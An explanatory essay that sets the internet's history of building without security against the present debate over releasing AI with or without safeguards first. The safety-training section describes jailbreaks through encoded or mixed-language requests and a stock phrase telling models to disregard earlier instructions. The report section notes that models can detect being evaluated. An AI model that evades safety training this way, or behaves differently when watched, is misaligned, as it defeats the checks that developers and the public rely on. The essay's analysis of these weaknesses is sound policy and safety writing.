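# Release first or safeguards first: what the internet's security history says about releasing AI

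## How the internet came to be built without security

Researchers working for the US Department of Defense drew up the internet's basic rules for exchanging data between computer networks in the 1970s. They designed the rules for a small community of users who mostly knew one another, and included no general way to check who was sending what. The internet then grew far beyond that community, and engineers have spent the decades since retrofitting security onto a system already in use.

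People who disagree about how companies should release artificial intelligence (AI) cite this history for opposite purposes. Deploy-first is the view that developers should release a technology widely and early, then find and fix problems as people use it. Safeguards-first is the view that developers must build protections, and show that they work, before wide release. People can also hold positions in between, such as wanting strict safeguards against a few severe dangers and quick release for everything else. Those who lean toward deploy-first point out that the internet was released insecure and flourished, while those who lean toward safeguards-first point out that the repairs are still going on.

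### A network among colleagues

The internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, began operating in 1969. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for it so that researchers could share scarce computers at a distance. It used packet switching, in which the sending computer splits a message into small packets that travel separately and the receiving computer puts them back together. ARPA soon had radio and satellite networks as well and wanted to connect them all. It did so with two protocols, or sets of rules for formatting and exchanging data: the Transmission Control Protocol and the Internet Protocol, together known as TCP/IP. They became the ARPANET's only working protocols on 1 January 1983 (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, *From TCP/IP to MCP*, 2026).

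In 1982 a network database listed about 200 host computers, according to the US Congress's auditing office (GAO, 1989). Alex McKenzie, an engineer at BBN, the firm that built the ARPANET's switching machines, recalled in Xconomy's *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* that his colleagues were friendly people who were "not trying to break anything". He also thought of the network as a prototype and assumed that the builders of a later network would learn from its mistakes.

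*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (Clark, 1988) lists seven design goals for the internet in order of importance. The first was to keep communication going when networks or gateways fail, and the last was to account for the use of resources. The word "security" does not appear in the list. When Clark reread the paper in 2013, he noticed that even the passage about surviving failures never suggests that someone might cause them on purpose. The universities and agencies that owned the computers were responsible for protecting them, on the theory that each site knew best how much protection it needed.

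One example, from *Attack Class*, a tutorial on forged addresses, is a packet's return address. Each packet carries the address of the computer it is going to and the address of the computer it came from. Machines along the route generally read only the destination, so the sender can fill in any source address, even one that belongs to no machine, and the packet will still arrive. A protocol that trusts its users is one that doesn't check information like this.

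On a network shared by colleagues, a computer with the wrong address was usually an accident. In *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, Steven Bellovin recalls that at Bell Labs in the 1980s, somebody plugged a new workstation into the wrong cable, and its software gave it the address of the gateway for the whole network. This worried him because someone could also do such a thing on purpose.

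### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. It exploited two vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. One was in sendmail, a program that delivered mail, and the other was in fingerd, a program that gave out public information about users. The worm also guessed passwords and used lists of "trusted hosts", machines that let each other's users log in without a password. GAO noted that these lists were not a software flaw. People used them to avoid typing passwords, but once the worm was inside one machine on a local network, the lists let it into the rest.

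Nobody was in charge of counting the machines the worm infected, and the usual figure of 6,000, about a tenth of the 60,000 or so then connected, is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. According to GAO, somebody at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the machines there, and others reportedly applied that share to the whole internet, although not every site had as many vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) gives a figure of at least one computer in 20, which fits the top of the Harvard range. The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes to the program would have let it do so.

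By late on 3 November, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had posted patches (changes that remove flaws from released software) for both programs. News of the patches spread by telephone and through what *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) called the "old boy network" of Unix experts. By the evening of 4 November, most sites were free of the worm. A reader who favors releasing first can fairly take this as a case where a released system failed in use and its users repaired it within two days.

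GAO's investigators also looked at what happened afterwards. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two holes. One large vendor explained that it sold several kinds of computer, each with several versions of the operating system, so a single fix required about a dozen patches. In later break-ins, intruders used another hole that was already known. One site had never received the fix from its vendor, and another had received it but not installed it.

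### Flaws that a patch could not reach

Bellovin had nearly finished *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, published in April 1989, when the worm struck. He described attacks that would work even if every programmer had followed the protocols correctly, and set aside programming mistakes of the sort the worm had used.

One attack exploits the unchecked return address to break into a computer. Opening a TCP connection takes three messages. The caller sends a starting number, the server answers with a starting number of its own, and the caller sends that second number back to show that the answer arrived. A caller who forges his source address never sees the answer, because it goes to the machine at that address. But computers running Berkeley's version of Unix raised their starting number by fixed, known amounts. An attacker could connect once under his own address, read the number,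 work out the next one, and complete the forged exchange without seeing the server's answer. If the forged address belonged to a trusted host, the server would then carry out his commands. Robert Morris, who later wrote the worm, discovered this attack.

Following the TCP standard exactly would not have stopped the attack. The standard called for a counter that advanced about 250,000 times a second, and Bellovin calculated that an attacker would still have a reasonable chance of succeeding in about two hours and would almost certainly succeed within a day.

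Bellovin later conceded that he had blamed the official protocols too much. The practice of accepting an address as proof of identity came from Berkeley's software, and no standard had endorsed it. TCP's designers had never promised that the starting numbers were hard to guess, but other people built systems that assumed they were. The correction is fair, but it doesn't make the problems easier to fix. Bellovin studied protocols because their faults, unlike passing bugs, are very hard to fix if new machines must keep working with all the old ones.

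The burden of adding a safeguard can grow over time, as it did with his own remedy. In 1989 he had written that the extra computing needed to generate unpredictable numbers did not matter. By the time he devised a scheme for generating them, the operators of very large web servers cared a great deal about how fast they could open connections, and fewer of them adopted it than he had hoped.

### Commercial opening and lock-in

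The number of internet hosts grew from about 20,000 to more than 60,000 in the two years to early 1989. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, said in eWeek's *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future* that commercial services arrived in about 1989 and that the general public followed with the World Wide Web and the first graphical browsers. The last restrictions on commercial traffic ended in 1995. By then TCP/IP had beaten OSI, the rival that governments and standards bodies had backed, and the new users inherited protocols from a community they had never belonged to.

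Engineers' habits were also slow to change. Brian Carpenter, a long-serving internet engineer, recalls in Carpenter (2026), *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, that the sentence in his title entered the internet's standards documents in March 1992 and that authors used it liberally for a long time. March 1992 was more than three years after the worm, so the innocence of the 1970s can't fully explain the neglect of security.

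Growth also meant that more people had to agree to any change. Paul Vixie, an engineer who worked on the system that translates names into internet addresses, told Axios in *We built the internet to be insecure* that he and his peers had designed every application as if for "a boy in a plastic bubble". His example of the result is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to share information about where to send traffic. It has known flaws, and its last new version dates from the 1990s, when only a thousand people had to agree to change it. So many companies and institutions now depend on it that Vixie considers such a change almost impossible.

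This is lock-in, the state in which a design is so widely adopted that no single user will bear the expense of replacing it. The unchecked return address is a good example. Clark reports that over the years engineers have proposed adding signed source addresses and other protections to the core of the internet. None of the proposals seems to have caught on.

### Neglected, unaffordable or discouraged

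Historians disagree about why the designers left security out, and so do the designers themselves. The usual answer is that nobody thought of it, and Vixie and McKenzie both come close to saying so. Clark finds it odd that his 1988 paper never used the word "security" and admits that he can hardly reconstruct the mind-set behind the omission. Yet he also remembers an early understanding that the computers at either end of a connection should protect their messages by encryption. By that account, the designers planned for security but left others to provide it.

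Cerf has attributed the lack of security mainly to haste. In a Business Insider interview, which appeared in South China Morning Post's *The internet was born with two major flaws* and The Herald's *Internet born with two big flaws, says founding "father" Cerf*, he said that he had been working on the network for five years and wanted to see whether it ran. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, had just appeared, and he did not want to stop and build it in. In Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, he puts more weight on bad luck, describing the 1976 paper on the method as speculative mathematics, with no practical unclassified version available when he and his colleagues standardised the protocols in 1978. The accounts are compatible, since an algorithm on paper is some way from working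 software, but only the first describes leaving the cryptography out as a choice.

Cerf adds that even if security had been ready, it might have stifled the network. Most early users were students, who would have lost their keys and locked themselves out.

Bradley Fidler, a historian of the early internet, told Xconomy that the story of a trusting community is "not wrong, but it's incomplete". The Defense Department was building encrypted networking at the same time. *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017) describes an encryption device for packet networks that BBN itself developed around 1973, and Fidler says a system was in operation by 1976. In *Cybersecurity governance*, Fidler (2017) argues that the department managed networks and network security separately and kept the security for military use. He calls its absence from the early internet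 "a necessary compromise" rather than an oversight. Recollections from inside the defence world fit his account. Bill Ricker (2026), in *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, describes a large programme of research on secure computers, funded mostly by branches of the department other than DARPA. In the same discussion, Greg Skinner remembers the government as far more relaxed about internet technology than about cryptography.

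Fidler's evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody had thought of security. It is weaker evidence against Cerf's point about students, because a military network can issue keys to its users and order them to keep the keys safe.

Some people also resisted security measures on principle. An ARPANET veteran told Xconomy about a meeting where most people preferred anonymity and voted down a kind of caller ID for the network. Bucknall and colleagues quote an objection from the period that scholars should not have to build "walls as high as the sky", which would also keep information from flowing.

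The reason the internet was built without security matters to the argument over AI. If the designers overlooked security, a more careful group might have added it with little effort, which supports putting safeguards first. If security would have driven users away, insisting on it could have made the internet much smaller, which supports releasing first. Fidler's account doesn't fit either side well, because the department that paid for the network had safeguards but kept them elsewhere. Much of the testimony was recalled decades later, and more than one of these explanations can be true.

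### Three claims from one story

People draw three claims from this history, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

One claim is that early design persists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, uses the internet to argue that early choices about technology and its governance "can create enduring path dependencies". The lock-in of the internet's insecure design is good evidence for this, but desirable features persist too. The historian Janet Abbate points out that anybody could attach anything to the internet at a time when AT&T fought to keep other firms' devices off its telephones. That openness has lasted, just as the insecurity has. The claim is a reason to take early choices seriously, but it doesn't settle whether to delay a release.

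Another is that later repair is difficult. Bucknall and colleagues give practical reasons, such as the need to keep working with old equipment, and economic ones, above all that a more secure protocol may do little for its first adopters until others join them. Cerf, however, says that security "is retrofittable into the internet". He and Vixie have different parts of the system in mind, which explains their apparent disagreement. Cerf's examples are encrypted web pages and login codes, which a website and its visitors can adopt without asking the networks between them, though even encrypted pages took about two decades to become common. Vixie is talking about email and routing, where a change needs agreement among many parties. How difficult a retrofit is seems to depend heavily on how many parties have to change together.

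The last claim is that the internet's benefits were worth its insecurity. A person can believe this and still accept that the early design stuck and has been expensive to repair. Judging the claim requires comparing the internet with the network that would have existed if its designers had waited for security. The designers are best placed to guess what that network would have been like, but they would be judging their own work. Cerf says he does not know whether building in a system of keys would have worked out, only that it might have made the network too difficult for many people to adopt.

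## The case for safeguards before release

People who want safeguards before release rely mainly on two of these claims: that early design persists and that later repair is difficult. Two of the most prominent advocates have run government agencies that defend computers against attack, so they have first-hand experience of the repairs.

### A warning from the people who do the repairs

In June 2023, about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Lindy Cameron, then chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the speech *Lindy Cameron at Cyber 2023, Chatham House* (2023). The excitement about AI reminded her of the internet boom of the 1990s, when, she said, people assumed the internet would be a benign place and gave little thought to building in security. Attackers still exploit some vulnerabilities that date from the internet's start. She concluded that people could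 not count on adding security to AI later, and that "unless we act now, we risk building a similarly flawed ecosystem for AI".

Her remedy was secure by design, the principle that a product's maker, not its user, is mainly responsible for securing it, from the start. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, was urging software companies to do the same. She asked AI developers to predict possible attacks while still building a system and to take responsibility for their suppliers' security too.

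She objects to developers who release first and count on repairs later, but she did not ask anyone to delay a release. She praised AI's benefits at length and complained that "dystopian hype" was distracting people from practical steps. Most of her examples concern the security of AI systems, such as whether an attacker can tamper with training data, rather than whether a model might do harm on its own. A developer could agree with the whole speech and still release a model the day the security work was finished. Her position is therefore a moderate version of safeguards first.

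The boom she remembers came several years after the Morris worm. This strengthens her comparison in one respect, because the companies of the 1990s had already had a warning, as AI developers have.

Mike Rogers, a former head of the US National Security Agency, gave much the same warning in 2025, according to The Register. In Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), Lisa Thee urges the industry to apply decades of cybersecurity experience before AI has consequences "we cannot easily reverse". Thee previously worked at Intel and now works on limits for autonomous AI at the Global Council for Responsible AI.

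### California's version

Cameron spent only a few paragraphs on the internet. The California Report on frontier AI, which Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025, gives the fullest version of the argument. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks and put safeguards in place before release, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

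The report bases its case on the persistence of early choices and on the policy window, a period when governments can act before a design becomes hard to change. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the United States had such a window with the internet and missed it.

Advocates of safeguards first begin with a 1976 article that counted 339 computer-related crimes in 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make computers more secure. They then turn to the Morris worm, whose creator became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. He received probation, a fine and community service, but the vulnerabilities remained. Because no rules had been made in advance, they argue, the courts became the default way to deal with a new kind of harm, and courts act case by case and after the event. A 2002 study for DARPA and the Air Force listed the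 parties with a stake in the network, which by then included commercial providers, governments, copyright holders and a much larger public. The flaws "had effectively become locked in", and Americans have suffered from them ever since.

Two parts of this account are weaker than the rest. The crimes of 1974 took place years before the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, so they show that people knew computers could be abused, but not that anyone had foreseen the internet's particular weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues write that researchers had identified the systemic vulnerabilities "decades earlier" than the worm, but the article they cite was published only twelve years before it.

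The idea of a window has better support than they give it. When the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP in 1983, the Defense Department could order every site to change. Nobody had that power after the network opened to commerce. Cerf and Fidler give different evidence on whether the department could have ordered everyone onto a *secure* set of protocols without imposing a greater burden than users would have tolerated.

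Bommasani and colleagues write that AI differs from the internet in "the possibility of isolated testing environments and greater control over deployment", although they think the principle of anticipating harm applies equally to both. If developers can test a model in isolation, asking for evidence of safety before release is more reasonable than it would have been for the internet, whose worst problems appeared only when strangers joined it. But control over deployment also makes later repair easier. The developer of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a partner's computers, can change or withdraw it after release, and so has less reason to wait. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release, because anyone may download and alter the model's trained parameters.

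According to the same report, models can often detect that someone is evaluating them, so isolated testing may underestimate the harm the models would do in use.

The report favours publishing safety information, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection, and a system for reporting harms that appear after release, on the ground that no safety policy will prevent every harm. These recommendations fall short of requiring approval before release, and the report takes no position on any bill.

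California then enacted something close to this in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, along with reports on their models' abilities and the results of their risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries of their internal assessments and report critical safety incidents. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* traces the law to the working group's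 report and notes that earlier proposals had included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI.

The most thorough official argument for safeguards first that draws on the internet's history contributed to a law that leaves the decision to release with the company. Under that law, a developer has to tell the public what its safeguards are, but it does not have to satisfy anybody that they are good enough before it releases a model.

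### The argument in steps

Cameron and the California Report both leave some steps unstated. With those filled in, the argument for safeguards before release runs as follows:

1. *Historical.* The internet's designers made early choices that left out general protection against hostile users.
2. *Historical.* Those choices outlasted the small community they suited, because changing them came to require agreement among too many parties.
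3. *Historical.* At an earlier stage, somebody could have added the protections at a bearable cost.
4. *About AI.* Developers and governments are now making choices about AI that will be similarly hard to undo once many people depend on them.
5. *About AI.* Developers can build adequate protections, and show that they work, before wide release.
6. *About AI.* The harm this would prevent is greater than the benefit people would lose by waiting.

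*Conclusion.* Developers should build protections, and show that they work, before they release AI widely.

There is good evidence that the internet was designed without protections and that this design persisted. The evidence that the protections would have been practical earlier is weaker, because nobody built a network with them at the time. Even if all the history is right, it can't establish any of the claims about AI. At most, it makes it more plausible that today's choices will be hard to undo.

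Cameron and the California Report focus mostly on that claim. Neither tries to estimate what people would lose by waiting. Without such an estimate, their argument supports only starting work on safeguards early, which many supporters of quick release would accept. The closest the California Report comes to an estimate is a few short examples of rules it credits with supporting both innovation and public trust: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts. Seat belts are an awkward example because governments made them compulsory long after cars were common.

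### Safety training as a retrofit

A technical version of the argument does not depend on what governments did or failed to do. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argues that developers already add safety to language models the way engineers added security to the internet, late and on top of an existing system.

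Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge and abilities, including dangerous ones. After the model has these abilities, the developer fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some of these examples show requests the model should refuse and how to refuse them.

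Williams-King and colleagues compare this to the Border Gateway Protocol, the routing system that Vixie considers almost impossible to change. Each network announces to its neighbours which internet addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. The protocol doesn't check whether the announcement is true, so a network can attract traffic meant for somebody else, by mistake or on purpose. Unless they redesign the system, engineers can only build a secure layer over the insecure one. Security added this way tends to leave gaps, because the new layer has to anticipate the many things the original design allows.

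Advocates of safeguards before release see a gap in safety training. A model can receive far more kinds of input than any set of examples can cover. It may refuse a request in plain English but accept the same request when it is encoded or written in a mixture of languages, perhaps because its safety examples never included that combination. The demonstrations are modest. In one, a small model did not refuse the encoded request, but its answer was close to nonsense. The models tested were OpenAI's from 2024, which have since been overtaken many times. Other evidence also supports the wider pattern. A stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions worked against OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, and a comparison of nine attack methods with four defences found the defences generally ineffective.

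They argue that this is partly because attacks take less effort than defences. Bloggers can find and share new ways round a model's safety training, while each defence takes research and more training, and often fails against the next attack. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences. Their precedent is a family of programming errors that let attackers overwrite a computer's memory. Writing programs in languages that do not permit these errors worked, whereas decades of work on defences did not end them in languages such as C.

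The comparison with routing is right about gaps but less convincing about lock-in, because a language model has one developer, who can retrain it without asking anybody. Williams-King and colleagues also concede that people can sometimes make a system safe after it is built by adding a secure layer, as they did on the internet. For most of the problems they discuss, though, they prefer to design for safety from the beginning.

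The proposed replacements for fine-tuning are not ready for use. Under one proposal, an AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that an action is harmless, and a simple program would check the proof before the action goes ahead. Checking the proof is easier than writing the definitions it depends on. Someone would first have to state mathematically what counts as harm or what a person intends, which the proposal's proponents acknowledge is difficult. Other proposals require only an estimate of the probability of harm.

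High assurance has also been expensive in ordinary software. According to the cited figures, NASA has spent about $30 million a year on a program of 400,000 lines, roughly $75 a line, to reach one error in every 100,000 lines. Professional programmers typically leave 15 to 50 errors in every thousand. A law requiring this kind of guarantee before release would have been close to a ban when those figures were cited. Anyone who wants safeguards first therefore has to say how good the safeguards must be, and the comparison with the internet doesn't help answer that.

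### Changing what a model learns

Developers can instead build safeguards in from the start, by changing the pretraining data or the design of the system around the model. Researchers have tested this since Williams-King and colleagues wrote, with some success.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment with several language models of 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. One version of the filter used a list of terms to flag suspect documents, then a trained program to select which of those to discard. This removed about 5 percent of the documents in the last phase of pretraining. The researchers replaced them with documents that had been flagged but not discarded, so that the training text still contained a similar amount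 of science.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, reports that the filtered models resisted tampering through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of text about biological threats. But safety fine-tuning can be fragile. The review cites an argument that it often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them.

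The researchers did not try to make these small models competitive even with others of their size, and they tested them on answering questions rather than carrying out tasks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but still calls it the safer option while safeguards added after pretraining remain weak. The paper suggests that a company could give the public a filtered model and reserve the full one for trusted users.

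Timing seems to matter within pretraining too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safety material was added, then trained the models further on harmless mathematics data and measured how often attacks succeeded. In ordinary use, models did better when the safety material arrived at the outset or a fifth of the way through. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that removing or rewriting bad text is not enough. Its method inserts short reflections on safety into the pretraining text every few hundred tokens.

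Some developers now work at both stages. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer filtered the pretraining data, trained a separate version for safety, and then combined what that version had learned with the abilities of another. But the filter mostly removed duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and the developer left filters aimed at individual harms for the future. The more ambitious experiments therefore go further than this company did in practice.

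The reply seriously weakens the idea that there is only one chance to build safeguards into AI. Each new model gives its developer another chance to choose the data and the design, whereas nobody could retrain the internet. But the reply gives little support to the view that protection can wait until people are using the model. A developer has to filter the data before the model learns from it, and therefore before release, and the experiment on timing suggests that earlier is better. People who build on a finished model can't add this sort of safeguard themselves, because it requires large datasets, a great deal of computing and access to the training process.

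Lock-in is a more serious worry where many companies have to agree on a change. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond look for it in the protocols that connect AI agents to other systems. A developer can replace its own model without other companies' consent, but it can't single-handedly replace a protocol they all use.

### What supporters ask for now

By July 2026 the US government was close to completing a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that companies did not yet know how the review would work, which models it would cover, or whether it was really voluntary.

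Many on the safeguards-first side want safeguards to be mandatory. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for binding government safety standards and compulsory, independent evaluation of advanced models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition also wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", because some of the incidents that worried it involved unreleased models. The internet's history offers little evidence about the danger from unreleased models, since its designers' mistakes did most of their damage after outsiders joined the network.

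The letter appeals to the record of technology companies that set their own rules, and doesn't mention the internet's protocols. Senator Adam Schiff of California draws on similar experience in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), saying that Congress failed on social media and on foreign interference online and "cannot fail here". His lesson differs from Cameron's because he is describing companies that Congress chose not to regulate, while she was describing a technology whose builders gave security too little thought. His is a more direct reason for approval by an outsider, since careful engineers would solve the problem she described but wouldn't make up for the lack of regulation.

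Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this as a full licensing system and, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Independent organisations would test the models, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

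Two other proposals would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider that far too long at the current pace of AI. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

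People in this debate often warn of a closing window, but they use the idea to support quite different laws. Representative Scott Peters said that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" in a July 2026 statement from Rep. Obernolte's office backing the original FRONTIER Act. He wanted uniform national rules in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a September draft from Senate negotiators that combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. The coalition that wrote to the Senate two days later opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

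If early choices persist, weak early laws will too. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, raised this objection to a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. He argued that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could "slam" the policy window shut, preventing stronger rules later. The California Report's chapter on tobacco describes a precedent, in which weaker federal regulation pre-empted the states' efforts to respond to the harm. The first federal step, in 1966, was a one-line warning on each packet, after the tobacco companies had lobbied against anything stronger.

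## The case for open release and later repair

Supporters of early release see the same history as a success. In their account, the internet spread because its builders released a simple system that worked, governments mostly left it alone, and people repaired the faults once they knew which ones mattered. They argue that a safer network that took longer to release would have lost to one released sooner.

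### Working code against a complete standard

For most of the 1980s, governments and large companies expected Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), not TCP/IP, to become the world's standard for computer networks. In IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, the historian Andrew Russell explains why it didn't. Representatives of the British computer industry proposed the project in 1977, and the International Organization for Standardization took it on. The project aimed to produce a complete set of standards in seven layers, from the physical wiring up to applications such as email, so that computers from different makers could work together.

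According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost all governments outside the United States opposed adopting the internet, which they regarded as a non-standard American technology. Although the US government had paid for TCP/IP, its Commerce Department told federal agencies in 1988 that any computer they bought after August 1990 had to use the rival OSI protocols.

Anyone interested could help design OSI, and each proposal had to pass through four stages. Delegates argued over whether a standard should read "you will comply" or "you should comply". They also disagreed about the basic design. Computer engineers wanted each packet to travel independently, as on the internet, while telephone engineers wanted a connection set up first, much as in a phone call. Neither group gave way, so the standard included both designs, which made it larger and more complicated.

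The internet's engineers worked in the opposite order. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that maintains most internet standards, required a working implementation with each proposal and revised the design as people used it. In 1992 David Clark summed up its approach as "rough consensus and running code". By then, many of the committees designing OSI were using email over TCP/IP for their own work.

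In 1989 Brian Carpenter, then an advocate of OSI, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that to a company's head of computing, TCP/IP was "free, available, you just have to load it", whereas OSI was more complete but expensive. Manufacturers even had to buy the OSI standards on paper, one copy at a time.

In *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Vint Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson write that TCP/IP succeeded because it was lightweight, pragmatic and easy to deploy anywhere. People who favour early release add that a network that gave every user a key and checked every address would have been heavier and arrived later, and that people who needed to connect their computers would not have waited for it. Louis Pouzin, the French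 engineer whose packet design Cerf drew on, observed in 1991 that official policy always recommended OSI but that it was quicker to use TCP/IP or one manufacturer's own system. If they are right, the realistic alternative to an insecure internet may have been a set of closed corporate networks.

Russell's history is good evidence that delay can make a standard fail, but much weaker evidence that security would have caused such a delay. He blames OSI's slowness on the number of rival companies and professions that had to agree, not on its safeguards. TCP/IP came from a small group of ARPA contractors. Cerf had joined ARPA after an international committee rejected a proposal of his in 1975 as too risky and untested. So the internet's design process was less open than OSI's, although anyone could use the result for free. A group that small could have added protections without years of meetings,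 but OSI's failure doesn't show whether users would have tolerated them.

TCP/IP also had help unrelated to its simplicity. ARPA and another defence agency paid researchers to build it into popular operating systems, including Berkeley's version of Unix, and ARPA's contractors had to adopt it in 1983 to stay connected. In *OSI*, a 2013 mailing-list message about Russell's article, the internet engineer Noel Chiappa called the history accurate but thought it paid too much attention to committees. He considered TCP/IP's head start in users "really a Big Deal", because a network is more useful when more people are on it. Releasing early is one way to get a head start, but in this case a government order helped.

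Working code could also leave problems that were hard to fix later. The designers of TCP/IP had not foreseen how many addresses the network would need. In 1992 some of the internet's leaders proposed borrowing a protocol from OSI, and the engineers revolted. Russell attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Dave Crocker, who helped run the standards process at the time, disputes this (Crocker 2013, in *OSI*). He says the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance until the leaders chose it before the engineers had finished comparing the candidates. The engineers settled on their own replacement later in the 1990s. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it still serves only about half of internet users, because it does not work with the old system and early adopters bore much of the expense.

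### The rules of the 1990s

American politicians who cite the internet's success are usually talking about regulation rather than protocols. Their main precedent is the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which the Clinton administration published in July 1997 and which reversed an earlier position. Simon, in the *Wilson Quarterly*, quotes Al Gore saying in December 1992 that the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and then hand them to industry.

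By 1997 the White House wanted the private sector to lead in online commerce. Governments were to avoid "undue restrictions" and keep any necessary rules minimal, predictable and simple. The administration expected online commerce to be worth tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century, and worried that taxes, licensing and limits on content would hold it back. Its main argument was that business models changed so fast that regulations were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". In the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), Clinton directed federal agencies to follow the same principles.

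The administration was less relaxed about encryption, one of the main tools for securing the internet. It had loosened its controls on exporting encryption but not abolished them. It also promoted products with key recovery, a way to retrieve lost keys, and wanted a law governing when officials could obtain the recovery information. A supporter of early release can argue that if Washington had insisted on security before commerce, it might well have chosen a kind of security that gave the police a way in.

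Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has long promoted "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be able to try new technologies without first seeking approval, while governments deal with harms as they appear. In September 2025 he told a House subcommittee that America's philosophy was "try-first" and Europe's "regulate-first". He said Congress had let digital technology be "born free" in the 1990s and should do the same for AI (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

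Thierer's proposals were less sweeping than the slogan. He wanted Congress to stop states from regulating the most advanced models, but he also wanted federal bodies to oversee their safety and security, and he was open to new transparency requirements or liability rules. States could still punish harmful uses under their ordinary laws. He mainly objected to making developers prove their innocence in advance.

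### The 1990s model applied to AI

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has made the comparison between AI and the internet most insistently. At a hearing in May 2025, recorded in *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), he asked Congress to learn from "the dawn of the internet", when Washington chose regulation that was "intentionally and decisively light touch". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that America should repeat its approach to the internet. He said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", although two years earlier he had told Congress that he welcomed regulation.

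Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act that September. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz*, the bill would let AI developers and users request a two-year waiver from a federal rule that hindered them if they committed in writing to reducing risks to health and consumers. Other laws would still apply. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reported that, at the same hearing, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios called varying state AI laws "anti-innovation".

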